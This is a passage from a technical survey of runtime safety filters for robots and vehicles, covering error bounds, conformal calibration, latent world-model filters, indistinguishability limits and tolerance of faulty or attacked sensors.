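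The learned filter takes hardly any time compared with the standard one. It was safe in every run, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The tests did not include the original filter of Dean and colleagues, and the error in every run was constant and within the bound given to the filter. The February and August comparisons are consistent because GUARDIAN did well on a problem that meets its assumptions and badly on one that doesn't. A designer choosing between the filters therefore needs to know whether one direction of command is always safe.

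In the final experiment, a robot dog had to walk past two obstacles using only its own odometry, which underestimated the distance walked by up to 18%. The researchers also added a sideways error of 15 cm. The robot hit an obstacle in three of ten trials with the standard filter and in none with the learned filter. Ten trials are too few to exclude chance, but the recorded paths show how the errors caused the collisions. In some trials, the robot had walked further than it estimated, so it reached the second obstacle too early. The error bound given to the learned filter grew during each trial to cover this drift.

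### Filters that work with probabilities

An uncertainty set treats every possible state alike, however unlikely it is. A filter that instead uses a belief, which is a probability distribution over states, can ignore states that are improbable enough. Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s, and the gap is 20 m with probability 95% and 14 m with probability 5%. A set-based filter brakes at 3 m/s². A belief-based filter permits coasting if it accepts a 10% risk of violating the barrier condition, but brakes if it accepts only a 1% risk.

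In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) represent the belief about the system's state with thousands of sample states and still compute each command with a small quadratic program. Earlier filters of this kind limited the risk separately at each moment, so the risk over a whole run could be much larger. Vahs and colleagues extend the limit to a finite period.

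Their robot also has to reduce uncertainty about its own position. It starts at an unknown position on a known map and locates itself by detecting when it bumps into walls. If its position is too uncertain, it can neither stay safe nor know that it has reached the goal. One controller steers it towards wall contacts that help locate it, another steers it towards the goal, and the safety filter checks the commands of both. The separate filter can run much more often than a planner that handles all three tasks together. In simulations and on a space-robotics test platform, this design was safer and more successful than existing planners that treat the tasks as one problem.

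#### Uncertainty about other people

Filters can also allow for uncertainty about what another person will do. In *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, a car approaches someone crossing the road who may be a pedestrian, moving at up to about 2 m/s, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8 m/s. A conventional filter must allow for the rider's speed throughout. The paper's belief-space filter updates the probability of each type from the person's movements and stops considering a type once its probability drops below 20%. Its safe set covers both positions and beliefs, so when choosing whether to brake, the filter accounts for what the car will learn a moment later.

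The danger is that the filter excludes the correct type. If it has ruled out a Segway rider and the person is one, they could be 6 m further along after a second than the filter allows for. The study's simulated opponent learned to exploit this inference by moving in ways that kept the belief almost evenly split between the types.

A neural network represents the safe set, so engineers have to check it by sampling. They draw starting states from the set, simulate a run from each and count the unsafe runs. If all of 299 independent runs are safe, they can claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of starting states in the set lead to a violation. If one run is unsafe, they need 473 runs in total to make the same claim. If too many runs are unsafe, the standard procedure is to shrink the safe set everywhere, even if all the failures come from one area where the inference about the other person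 is poor. The study instead verifies and uses the filter only where this inference is likely to be reliable. In the simulated crossing, this certified a much larger safe set than the standard procedure.

The 1% is a share of starting states drawn from a chosen distribution, so the risk can exceed 1% if the proposer tends to steer the car into the unsafe states.

#### Shields with an unreliable sensor

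The same choice between sets and probabilities arises for shields on finite models. Suppose the simplified car that moves a whole number of cells per cycle has speed 2, and its sensor reports a gap of 3 cells. If the report is exact, the shield permits braking or keeping the same speed. If the report may be wrong by one cell, the true gap could be 2, and keeping the same speed would reduce it to 0 with the car still at speed 2, making a collision unavoidable. A shield that allows for every possible gap therefore permits only braking.

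After this step, the shield can combine the old range with the new reading. The gap was between 2 and 4 cells and is now between 1 and 3. A new reading of 3 cells would, on its own, mean a gap of 2 to 4, so combining it with the old range leaves only 2 or 3. The shield therefore has to calculate with sets of possible gaps instead of single gaps, and a model with *n* states has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 such sets.

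If the error probabilities are known, the shield could instead allow actions that carry some risk. If a report of 3 cells is correct 90% of the time and the true value is otherwise 2, keeping the same speed carries a 10% risk of an unavoidable collision. Combining several reports, however, also requires knowing whether their errors are independent.

### Where the error bound comes from

All these guarantees depend on the error bound or on the probabilities that replace it. Cosner and colleagues obtained their 0.4 m bound by comparing the camera's estimates with position measurements from a motion-capture system outside the robot. Such a comparison gives the largest error in the recorded trials, but a different floor, different lighting or a longer drive could produce a larger one.

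GUARDIAN computes part of its bound with a formal proof, but that part covers only how much the network's output could change if someone altered the reading. The designers have to supply a separate limit on the estimate's error when the reading is unaltered. They say engineers can determine and verify this limit by calibration after training.

For networks trained on labelled images, Dean and colleagues use a simplified model in which the error in state *x* is at most

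$$L\gamma+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_\gamma(x)}},$$

where *n*<sub>γ</sub>(*x*) is the number of training examples within a distance γ of *x*, and *L* and σ depend on the smoothness of the problem and the noise in the labels. Four times as many nearby examples halve the second term. This tells engineers to collect most data where the filter tolerates least error, which usually isn't where a machine spends most of its time. But Dean and colleagues note that machine-learning theory mostly studies average errors, whereas a filter needs a limit in every single state. In their own simulation with a learned estimator, the filter assumed a limit of 0.2, and the largest error in the run was 0.201. The simulated Segway stayed within its limits anyway, but an error of that size is outside what the theorem covers.

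#### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction gives a bound without any model of the network. Engineers record *k* errors, sort them from smallest to largest, and use the *r*-th one as the bound, where

$$r=\lceil (k+1)(1-p)\rceil$$

and *p* is the accepted probability that a new error exceeds the bound. The brackets mean rounding up. With 99 recorded errors and *p* = 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest.

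Suppose the new error and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the hundred is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. This holds for any distribution of errors. The method needs at least (1 − *p*)/*p* recorded errors, which is 19 for *p* = 5%, 999 for 0.1% and nearly a million for one in a million.

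Images from the same drive are too alike for their errors to count as separate samples, so engineers can use one number per drive instead, such as the largest error. With 99 drives, the 95th smallest of these maxima bounds the error throughout a new drive with 95% probability, if the new drive is exchangeable with the old ones.

This probability is again an average, so the bound may fail in every run in fog if such runs are rare enough.

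A new proposer can break exchangeability even if the sensors stay the same. Suppose the gap reading is always 0.3 seconds old, and engineers calibrate with a cautious proposer that drives towards stationary obstacles at 5 m/s. Each reading overstates the gap by 1.5 m, so they set the bound at 1.5 m. A new proposer that drives at 20 m/s produces errors of 6 m, which exceed the bound in every run, so the filter's 95% guarantee no longer holds.

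Wan and colleagues point out that a statistical bound can hold for every proposer if its justification relies only on noise that the commands cannot affect. In this example, engineers could bound the delay instead of the distance. The delay is 0.3 seconds however the car drives, and the filter can multiply it by the current speed. This works because the cause of the error is known, which is rarely true when a neural network misjudges an image.

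### The risk that remains

The guarantee for every proposer required a limit on the probability that the filter accepts an unsafe command. Wan and colleagues show how an uncertainty set provides one. Let *C*<sub>*t*</sub> be the set in cycle *t*. They divide the risk over a run of *T* cycles into three parts:

$$P(\text{safety violation within } T \text{ cycles})\le \Gamma+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t+\eta .$$

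Γ bounds the probability that the true state lies outside *C*<sub>*t*</sub> in at least one cycle of the run, whatever the proposer does. δ<sub>*t*</sub> bounds the probability that the filter miscalculates in cycle *t* and accepts a command that is unsafe somewhere in the set. As before, η covers the argument for the fallback. The filter can accept a command that is unsafe in the true state only if one of the first two failures occurs, because a command that is safe throughout the set is safe in every state the set contains.

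A filter that tests commands with random simulations has a positive δ<sub>*t*</sub> in every cycle, and these terms add up over the run. If the filter instead uses a fixed calculation that provably accepts only commands in *U*<sub>common</sub>(*C*<sub>*t*</sub>), the check adds no statistical risk. Every δ<sub>*t*</sub> is then zero and the bound is Γ + η, so the remaining risk comes only from the state estimate and the fallback. Wan and colleagues recommend using such a calculation as a design rule.

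The rule requires a proof for the calculation, but both Segway studies estimated Lipschitz constants from the steepest slope among sampled states. The true constants could be larger, in which case the filter would sometimes subtract too little. Running the same calculation every time would not correct that error.

Γ is also easy to underestimate, because it refers to the whole state at once, whereas engineers often calibrate each quantity separately. If thirteen quantities each have a 95% interval and their errors are independent, all thirteen intervals are correct only 51% of the time. For normally distributed errors, Wan and colleagues calculate that each interval has to extend 2.89 standard deviations from the estimate, instead of 1.96, for all thirteen to be correct 95% of the time. Γ also has to include the probability that the software misses an object entirely, because the true state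 is then outside *C*<sub>*t*</sub>. The Segway and robot-dog experiments provide no evidence about this probability, because the researchers gave the filters the positions of the wall and the obstacles in advance.

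## Filters that read images and learned representations

Every filter described so far checks quantities that its designers chose in advance, such as a gap or a speed. For some hazards, nobody can write down a suitable state. Suppose a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The state would have to include the shape of the bag and the position of every sweet, and no practical formula predicts how they move when the arm pulls on the plastic. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether sweets have spilled onto the table.

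Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter that learns from images. They call it a latent safety filter because it replaces the state with a latent, a list of numbers that a neural network produces by compressing an image.

### How a latent filter works

The filter has four learned parts. An encoder turns each camera image into a latent *z*, and a dynamics network *f* predicts the next latent from the current one and a command *u*. Together they form a world model, which is trained on recordings of the robot's images and commands. A failure classifier ℓ, trained on labelled images, outputs a positive value for a safe latent and a negative value for a failure.

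The classifier only recognises a spill that has already happened. If the arm has just yanked the bottom of the bag upwards, the sweets will fall out whatever it does next, even though the image still looks harmless. The fourth part is therefore a safety value *V* that looks ahead:

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\;\max_u V\big(f(z,u)\big)\Big\}.$$

This is the value from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, calculated in discrete steps and with the latent in place of the state. It is negative if even the best commands lead to a failure. Each part has a counterpart in the braking car:

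| Part | Braking car | Latent filter |
|---|---|---|
| State | Gap and speed | Latent from the encoder |
| Dynamics | Laws of motion | Dynamics network |
| Allowed set | *d* ≥ 0 | Latents that the classifier marks as safe |
| Safe set | *d* ≥ *v*²/10 | Latents with *V* ≥ 0 |

In one test by Nakamura and colleagues, the latent has 544 numbers, far too many to compute *V* on a grid. They instead use reinforcement learning to train *V* and a fallback policy together in runs simulated by the world model, so this stage needs no further spills on the real robot. In use, the filter predicts the latent that the proposed command will lead to, and executes the command if *V* at that latent is above a small threshold. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

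In quantitative tests by Nakamura and colleagues, the filter cut the failures of a policy trained by imitation by 63.6%. However, none of the proofs for the car apply to this filter, because all four parts can be wrong. They write that even a perfectly computed *V* would only assure that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) also lets the operator choose the hazard after training, by supplying an image of the situation to avoid. The filter keeps the latent sufficiently different from that image's latent, so a robot that sweeps clutter off a table can avoid different regions on different days. Conformal calibration sets the required difference. The filter applies the same threshold to *V*, but the calibration covers only the similarity measure, not errors in *V*.

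### Latent barrier functions

A filter that switches to its fallback can prevent a spill but leave the bag on the table. A barrier filter instead changes the command just enough to make it safe, so it has to distinguish slightly safer commands from slightly riskier ones. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) found two reasons why existing latent filters make this distinction badly.

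One is the classifier, which is trained only on the labels "safe" and "failed", so its output is nearly constant on each side of the boundary and jumps in between. *V* then has almost the same value for every command until just before failure. They prove that, under certain conditions on the dynamics, the steepest slope of *V* is at most a fixed multiple of the classifier's steepest slope, so a smooth classifier ensures a smooth *V*. The proof doesn't show that a steep classifier always makes *V* steep, so the case for smoothing rests on their experiments. They smooth the classifier by penalising slopes that differ from a chosen value along lines between safe and failed latents, which requires no additional labels.

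The second reason is that *V* is trained mainly on the fallback's cautious commands, so it may be inaccurate for the commands a proposer would issue. The researchers therefore take half of the training runs from a policy that performs the task.

Their filter uses a network *Q*(*z*, *u*) that estimates the safety value after a command, much like the state-action barrier functions of He and colleagues. It samples up to 7,600 commands in about ten milliseconds and, from those that satisfy the barrier condition, picks the one closest to the proposed command. The table shows the results of 60 trials per filter with a real robot arm and a bag of sweets, 20 from each of three starting positions.

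| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, classifier not smoothed | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier, classifier smoothed | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Smoothing doubled the success rate. Sixty trials without a spill are compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%, and Nakamura and colleagues say the learned parts rule out a formal guarantee. Two features of the design also weaken the case for treating the filter as independent of the proposer. A filter trained on one policy's commands may be less accurate for that policy's replacement. Searching thousands of commands for one that passes a learned test is also another form of the retry problem, because the search can find commands for which *Q* is too high.

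### Hazards that the camera does not show

A latent filter can also fail because its images lack the information it needs. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this on two kitchen tasks with a real robot arm in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*

In the first task, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and the filter had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72 °C. With only a colour camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an added infrared camera, it lifted the pan in all 20. Kim and colleagues call the problem with the colour camera an estimation gap, meaning that the observations are not enough to determine whether the system is currently violating the requirement.

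In a simulation, a vehicle heated up while inside a hot zone, but the damage became visible in colour images only after the vehicle left. A filter trained on colour images learned to keep the vehicle in the zone, where it overheated without producing an image labelled as a failure. With infrared images, the filter drove the vehicle out in time.

In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera shows a spill clearly but can't show beforehand whether the bottle contains rice, which is a prediction gap. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model assigned a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused spills. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper did so for only one such sequence.

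#### Measuring the gaps

Engineers can look for an estimation gap before they build the filter, by measuring how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes:

$$\frac{H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)}{H(Y)} .$$

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty (entropy) of the label and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is what remains once the observation *X* is known. For the wax, Kim and colleagues estimated 22% for colour images and 80% for infrared. The colour camera looked much better when judged by ordinary accuracy, because a simple classifier on its images was right 87% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 63% when safe and unsafe cases counted equally, compared with 50% for guessing.

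The same measure gives 96% for colour images of the rice because it only covers spills that are already visible. To find a prediction gap, engineers have to run the world model several steps ahead and compare its predictions with what happened.

#### Two repairs and their cost

In the wax experiment, the researchers used the infrared camera only during training. The world model received colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although its colour camera couldn't measure temperature. It apparently learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, but not how to tell how hot the wax is. On a brightness scale where 0.75 counts as overheated, it intervened at 0.52 on average, with wide variation, while the filter with an infrared camera intervened at 0.70. The colour-only filter therefore often took the pan off the heat too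 early.

For the rice, the model stayed the same, but the threshold at which the filter intervenes changed. Conformal calibration on 50 recorded spills set each filter's threshold so that it should accept about 12% of the action sequences that cause a spill. The camera-only filter then had to refuse any sequence with a predicted failure probability of 0.02 or more, compared with 0.24 for the filter with touch.

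| Filter | Full bottle: poured | Empty bottle: poured |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

Each percentage comes from 50 trials. Both filters allowed the same share of spills, close to the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the camera-only filter refused 82% of the pours and the filter with touch refused 40%. The camera-only filter treated full and empty bottles almost alike, allowing 14% of pours from full bottles and 18% from empty ones, a difference of only two pours. After calibration it met its target, but only by refusing most pours from both full and empty bottles.

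### Safe and unsafe situations with the same latent

An encoder can also discard information in the image. If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent, any filter that uses only the latent and the command must treat them alike, just as a filter without road grip in its state treats wet and dry roads alike. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, use this limitation to define a count that engineers can make from recorded data.

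Each record contains a latent, a command and a label marking whether the fallback could still keep the machine safe after that command. Two records almost never have identical latents, so the researchers group similar latents and commands into cells. The overlap is the share of safe records whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

Take 110 records in three cells:

| Cell | Safe records | Unsafe records |
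|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

Cells B and C contain 50 of the 100 safe records, so the overlap is 50%. Consider a filter that makes one decision per cell. To accept no unsafe record, it must refuse B and C entirely, and with them the 50 safe records. It can accept everything in A, so 50% is also enough. In general, if cell *j* has *a*<sub>*j*</sub> safe and *b*<sub>*j*</sub> unsafe records, the smallest possible share of refusals is

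$$\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge 1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

which is the overlap.

The bound assumes that the filter accepts no unsafe records. If the filter could accept the one unsafe record in B, it would have to refuse only 20% of the safe records. The overlap also depends on cell size and would fall to zero if every record had its own cell. A trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell, so the bound does not apply to it directly. The overlap is therefore most useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size.

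#### Three designs in a maze

Mootz and colleagues made this comparison in a simulated maze. A planner steers a ball towards a goal, and a block stands in a different place in every episode. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity as numbers, but the block appears only in the camera images. The filter checks each action, and its fallback is to brake.

The experiment compared three ways to use the safety labels. The first design trains a classifier on the latent of the planner's world model, which was trained without the labels. The second adds the labels to the world model's training so that the planner and filter can share one latent. The third gives the filter a separate encoder trained only on the labels. Conformal calibration set each filter to accept 2% of hazardous actions, defined as those after which the ball touches a wall or the block.

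| Latent used by the filter | Overlap | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Trained jointly with labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

With the planner's latent, the filter met the 2% target overall but let through 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. The separate encoder reduced that share to 2.9% and halved the refusals of safe actions.

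To check whether the block was the reason, the researchers built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was dangerous in one and safe in the other. The planner's latent was practically identical in both scenes of each pair. The planner's filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The filter with the separate encoder made the correct decision in both scenes of 86% of the pairs. The images showed the block, but a world model that learns to predict its own next latent doesn't have to keep the block in that latent. Adding the labels to the world model's training helped in only 10% of pairs.

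The researchers then ran the planner with each filter. The table includes a reference filter that received the exact state from the simulator. The first two columns cover the 109 episodes in which the goal was reachable, and the last two cover all 150.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped before the goal | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Exact state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
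| Planner's latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as without a filter and had far fewer contacts, but it touched walls more often than with the other filters. The filter that used the planner's latent allowed few block contacts. This is weak evidence that it is safe, because it stopped the ball in most episodes, perhaps often before the ball got near the block. The 2% target also does not apply to these runs, because the calibration used random actions and the planner chooses its actions differently.

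All these results come from one simulated environment and one world model. The refusal rates also depend on how easily a small classifier can use a latent. On recorded data, the classifier given the exact state refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than the one given the separate encoder's output, even though the exact state contains everything relevant.

A separate encoder can recover information that the first encoder dropped, but only if that information is in the image. The colour images of the rice bottle don't show whether it is full, so a second encoder given the same images still couldn't determine that.

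#### Why the 2% target can hide the block

The target limits an average over all hazards. Suppose one hazard in ten comes from the block and the other nine come from walls. If the filter accepts 15.3% of block hazards and 0.5% of wall hazards, the overall rate is

$$0.1\times 15.3\%+0.9\times 0.5\%\approx 2.0\% .$$

A filter whose latent representation omits a hazard can compensate by being stricter about common hazards. If the omitted hazard is blocks, for example, accidents with them could become frequent if the machine moved to a site with more blocks.

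A designer can calibrate separately for this kind of hazard only if they know about it, and a 2% target needs at least 49 recorded block hazards. With the planner's latent, however, a filter that refused 98% of the dangerous scenes in the 600 pairs would also refuse 98% of their safe counterparts, because it can't tell them apart. Calibration can reveal this problem, but solving it requires a latent that retains information about the block.

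### From a safe latent to a safe machine

*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows that a latent barrier function that meets its condition at every moment may still guarantee nothing about the real machine, even if the model of the latent's motion is perfect.

One of their examples is a cart that balances a pole on a track extending 2 m to either side of the centre. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed in the latent. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on these two numbers and the force on the cart, not on where the cart is, so a model can predict the latent exactly. The researchers simulated two runs that began with the pole at the same angle. In the first, the cart started at rest in the centre. In the second, it started 1.5 m from the centre, moving at 0.5 m/s. The latents and commands were identical throughout, but the cart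 left one end of the track after 9.0 seconds in the first run and the other end after 1.8 seconds in the second. A monitor that reads only the latent and the commands could not have distinguished the runs.

When a guarantee does exist, it needs two margins. Let *h*(*x*) be the true safety margin and φ(*z*) the latent barrier function. If the model's prediction of how fast the latent changes is wrong by at most *e*, and φ has slope at most *L*, the real rate of change satisfies

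$$\dot\varphi\ge-\gamma\varphi-Le,$$

where γ is the constant in the barrier condition. The right side reaches zero at φ = −*Le*/γ, so φ can't fall below that level if it starts above it. This gives the first margin, which covers the model error.

The second margin covers everything the latent leaves out. For each latent, the designer picks a reference state in which φ does not overstate the true safety. The fibre defect *D*(*z*) is the largest amount by which *h* can be lower in another reachable state with the same latent. Together, the two margins give

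$$h(x)\ge\varphi(z)-D(z)\ge-\Big(\frac{Le}{\gamma}+D_{\max}\Big).$$

To guarantee that *h* stays nonnegative, the designer has to make the latent barrier stricter by both margins and then recheck that the available commands can meet the condition.

The second margin is finite if the missing quantities have a limited effect on safety, for example because they settle over time. It is infinite for the pole-only encoder, because the cart can be any distance away while the pole stands upright.

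Mootz and colleagues also trained encoders that compress the cart's four state variables into two numbers, the latent. Thirty encoders learned only to predict how the latent changes and to imitate an expert. Another thirty also had to keep the cart's position readable from the latent. For a cart at position *p*, *h* = 1 − |*p*|/2, so *h* is at most 1. The median estimate of the worst fibre defect was 0.80 for the first group and 0.03 for the second. Encoders in the first group sometimes gave almost the same latent to states near the centre, where *h* is about 1, and states near 1.5 m, where it is about 0.25.

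With both margins subtracted, the bound could show safety in some region for none of the 29 usable encoders in the first group and for 29 of the 30 in the second. Model error was larger on average in the second group, so ranking the groups by it would have favored the first. All but one of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track, so the comparison is about what engineers can show about an encoder, not how well it drove. Because the estimates come from samples of the true state, engineers can use them to reject a useless encoder but not to certify a good one.

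### When the world model predicts wrongly

The first of these margins depends on a known limit on the model's error, but a learned model's error can exceed any limit estimated from familiar data. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a world model trained without data of a car entering one of two danger zones. When they had the model predict the result of driving into that zone, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place outside it. A safety value learned from such predictions will rate the zone as safe.

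Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the next latent and to count strong disagreement between them as a failure, so the filter avoids unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards. Conformal calibration sets the disagreement threshold from familiar data, so it limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one, but not how often it misses an unfamiliar one.

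The networks can also all make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that moves 1.5 times as fast as in training when it enters a slippery zone. The networks' disagreement hardly changed, and the car hit an obstacle. The filter from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* also failed, because it compares its safety value with the target used to train that value, and both came from the same wrong model.

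Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent with the one the encoder computes from the next image. When recent errors are large, the filter searches the latents within a larger radius of its prediction and uses the lowest safety value it finds. In the slippery zone, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away in time.

They also tested four filters on a real arm that throws a tomato into a bin, by replaying recorded commands that had succeeded or failed. When the camera images were ten steps old, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the others. It took about 40 milliseconds per step, within the 67 available, while the others took 17 to 18. In a simulated task with a vase, the filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures under altered conditions, but it often stalled.

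The theorem behind the method guarantees much less than these results suggest. With the settings used on the real arm, a ten-second run has 150 steps, and the theorem guarantees with 75% probability only that the error exceeds the radius in at most about 56% of them. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal say that the method reacts to errors and provides no formal safety guarantee.

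The method also works only if the error appears in the latent representation. With the pole-only encoder, predictions match the encoded images perfectly even as the cart runs off the track, so the radius would stay small. With an opaque bottle, the prediction may look right until rice starts to fall out.

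## Limits of the available information and the value of independent sensing

If a safe state and a dangerous one produce almost the same sensor readings, no filter can avoid both false acceptances and false refusals. Wan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the two errors combined.

### Two states with similar readings

Take two possible states and a command that is safe in one and unsafe in the other. Let β be the probability that the filter refuses the command in the safe state, and α the probability that it accepts the command in the unsafe state. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that any event in the readings has in the two states. This difference, the total variation distance, measures how distinguishable the states are. It is 0 if the readings have the same distribution in both states and 1 if the readings always reveal which state is the true one. For every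 filter,

$$\alpha+\beta+\delta\ge 1 .$$

In the safe state, the filter accepts the command with probability 1 − β. Acceptance depends only on the readings and the filter's own random choices, so its probability differs by at most δ between the safe and unsafe states. The filter therefore wrongly accepts the command in the unsafe state with probability at least 1 − β − δ. For example, if δ is 0.2 and the filter refuses the command 10% of the time in the safe state, it accepts the same command at least 70% of the time in the unsafe state.

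Such numbers can arise in ordinary situations, as the braking car shows. At 10 m/s, coasting for another tenth of a second is safe if the gap is 11.5 m and unsafe if it is 10.5 m. If a single distance reading has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 m, δ is about 0.2. The best possible rule accepts coasting whenever the reading exceeds some threshold. A threshold of 8.9 m gives 10% false refusals at 11.5 m, but the filter then accepts coasting at 10.5 m 78% of the time.

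The bound also fits the rice-bottle experiment of Kim and colleagues. With only a camera, their filter accepted 14% of pours from full bottles and refused 82% of pours from empty ones. These error rates add up to 96%, so the distinguishability δ of the camera readings must have been at least 0.04. With a touch sensor, the corresponding error rates were 14% and 40%, so δ must have been at least 0.46. Each rate comes from 50 trials, so both lower bounds are rough.

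More readings can raise δ, but a better neural network can't, because the proof covers every calculation on the same readings. For the car, about 43 independent readings would raise δ to 0.9, but at ten readings a second the car would travel 43 m while collecting them. Averaging also wouldn't remove a constant sensor error, because the error would be the same in every reading.

A machine can sometimes get more informative readings by acting. Briefly testing the brakes gives information about road grip, and Gao and colleagues note that a small push can reveal how an object responds to force. Wan and colleagues extend the bound to the best possible series of such tests. If no test makes the readings differ between the two states, δ stays at zero however long the machine tests. Wan and colleagues credit the basic idea for this case to 1980s research on supervisory control, which found that a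 controller can't make different decisions in situations it can't tell apart. They add the trade-off when the readings differ a little.

### Acting without knowing which state is true

δ is zero for the car that can't measure road grip, because its readings are the same on dry and wet roads. At 10 m/s and 20 m from an obstacle, it may coast on a dry road but must brake at 2 m/s² on a wet one.

The operator can exclude wet roads by design, for example by using the vehicle only in a dry warehouse. The filter may then rely on dry-road braking, and the risk in the design argument includes the probability that the floor gets wet anyway.

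If the vehicle has to work on both kinds of road, the filter can approve only commands that are safe on both. At 20 m, that means braking at 2 m/s² or harder.

Sometimes no proposed command is safe in both states, as when a robot would have to steer left around a pillar in one state and right in the other. The filter then has to use the fallback, which must be safe in both. The car therefore has to start full braking with at least 16.7 m left, its stopping distance on a wet road.

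According to Wan and colleagues, these are the only three options if the filter must be safe in every state consistent with the readings. An operator who is willing to accept some risk has other options, such as permitting coasting when a wet road is unlikely enough.

### How many sensors can be wrong

Additional sensors can make two states distinguishable, but only if enough of their readings are right. In the preprint *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (October 2026), Al-Eryani, of the company NeuroBazar, derives a condition for how many wrong readings a filter can tolerate. The paper's example is a learned controller that balances load between the cells of a mobile network, with a filter that hands control to a fallback before a cell overloads.

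Suppose up to *q* of a filter's measurement channels may be wrong by any amount, and the filter must guarantee safety without interrupting the proposer while the true state is well inside the safe set. For a system with linear dynamics and no measurement noise, Al-Eryani proves that this is possible if and only if the channels that remain after removing any 2*q* still determine the state. The proof that this condition is necessary also assumes that the proposer can reach the states that the filter would confuse.

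The number is 2*q* because the filter has to compare two explanations of the same readings, and each may treat up to *q* channels as wrong. Two states can therefore both explain the readings if their correct readings differ on at most 2*q* channels. If they differ on more, at least one explanation would need more than *q* wrong channels, which rules it out.

Suppose two sensors measure the same gap and report 14 m and 20 m, and at most one is wrong. Either value could be the true one. If a third sensor reports 14 m, the gap must be 14 m, because a gap of 20 m would mean that two sensors were wrong. Tolerating one wrong reading therefore takes three sensors that measure the same quantity, and tolerating two takes five.

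With noise, the correct sensors no longer agree exactly. Suppose there are three sensors and each correct one may be off by up to half a metre. Any gap within half a metre of at least two of the readings is then within one metre of the true gap, since at least one of those two sensors is correct.

Two sensors are still useful. A filter that keeps both 14 m and 20 m in its uncertainty set brakes for 14 m, which is safe in either case, but a single wrong reading can then stop the car on an empty road. Al-Eryani proves more generally that a filter that allows for every state consistent with the readings stays safe even if the redundancy condition fails, as long as the true state is among them, but it may hand control to the fallback unnecessarily.

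He compared several filters in a simulation where too many readings were wrong for the condition to hold, and counted loads above 1 as unsafe. A filter that acted on only one of the consistent states let the load reach 52.9, while one that acted on all of them switched to the fallback at step 13 and kept the load below 0.6. When he left out the calculation that brings the estimate forward to the present, the second filter also failed, because its estimate described the state several steps earlier.

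#### The part of the state that matters for safety

A filter doesn't need to distinguish between states that require the same decision. For a car that can only brake, an obstacle 14 m away requires the same braking whether it is a wall or a parked van. Al-Eryani therefore relaxes the condition so that the channels left after removing any 2*q* have to determine only the quantities in the safety requirement.

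In his simulated network of six cells and eight channels, the filter could tolerate one wrong channel if it had to protect every cell, two if the requirement concerned overload in a single cell, and three if it concerned only the total load. Relaxing the requirement doesn't always help. The filter could still tolerate only one wrong channel when the requirement covered three of the six cells, and he found no improvement in networks arranged as a one-way chain.

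Trusted channels made a bigger difference. These are measurements made inside the base station, which Al-Eryani assumes are correct. With two trusted channels, the network could tolerate one wrong reading from the other six channels. With three, it could tolerate wrong readings from all six, because the trusted channels were enough to determine the state. A designer may therefore gain more from one set of dependable sensors that covers the safety requirement than from many more sensors of doubtful quality.

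These results come from linear models and simulations, and they require the designer to know *q*. For a car with three cameras, *q* = 1 is a reasonable assumption if cameras fail one at a time. But in fog all three may miss the same obstacle, and a majority vote would then give the wrong answer.

### Errors with a shared cause

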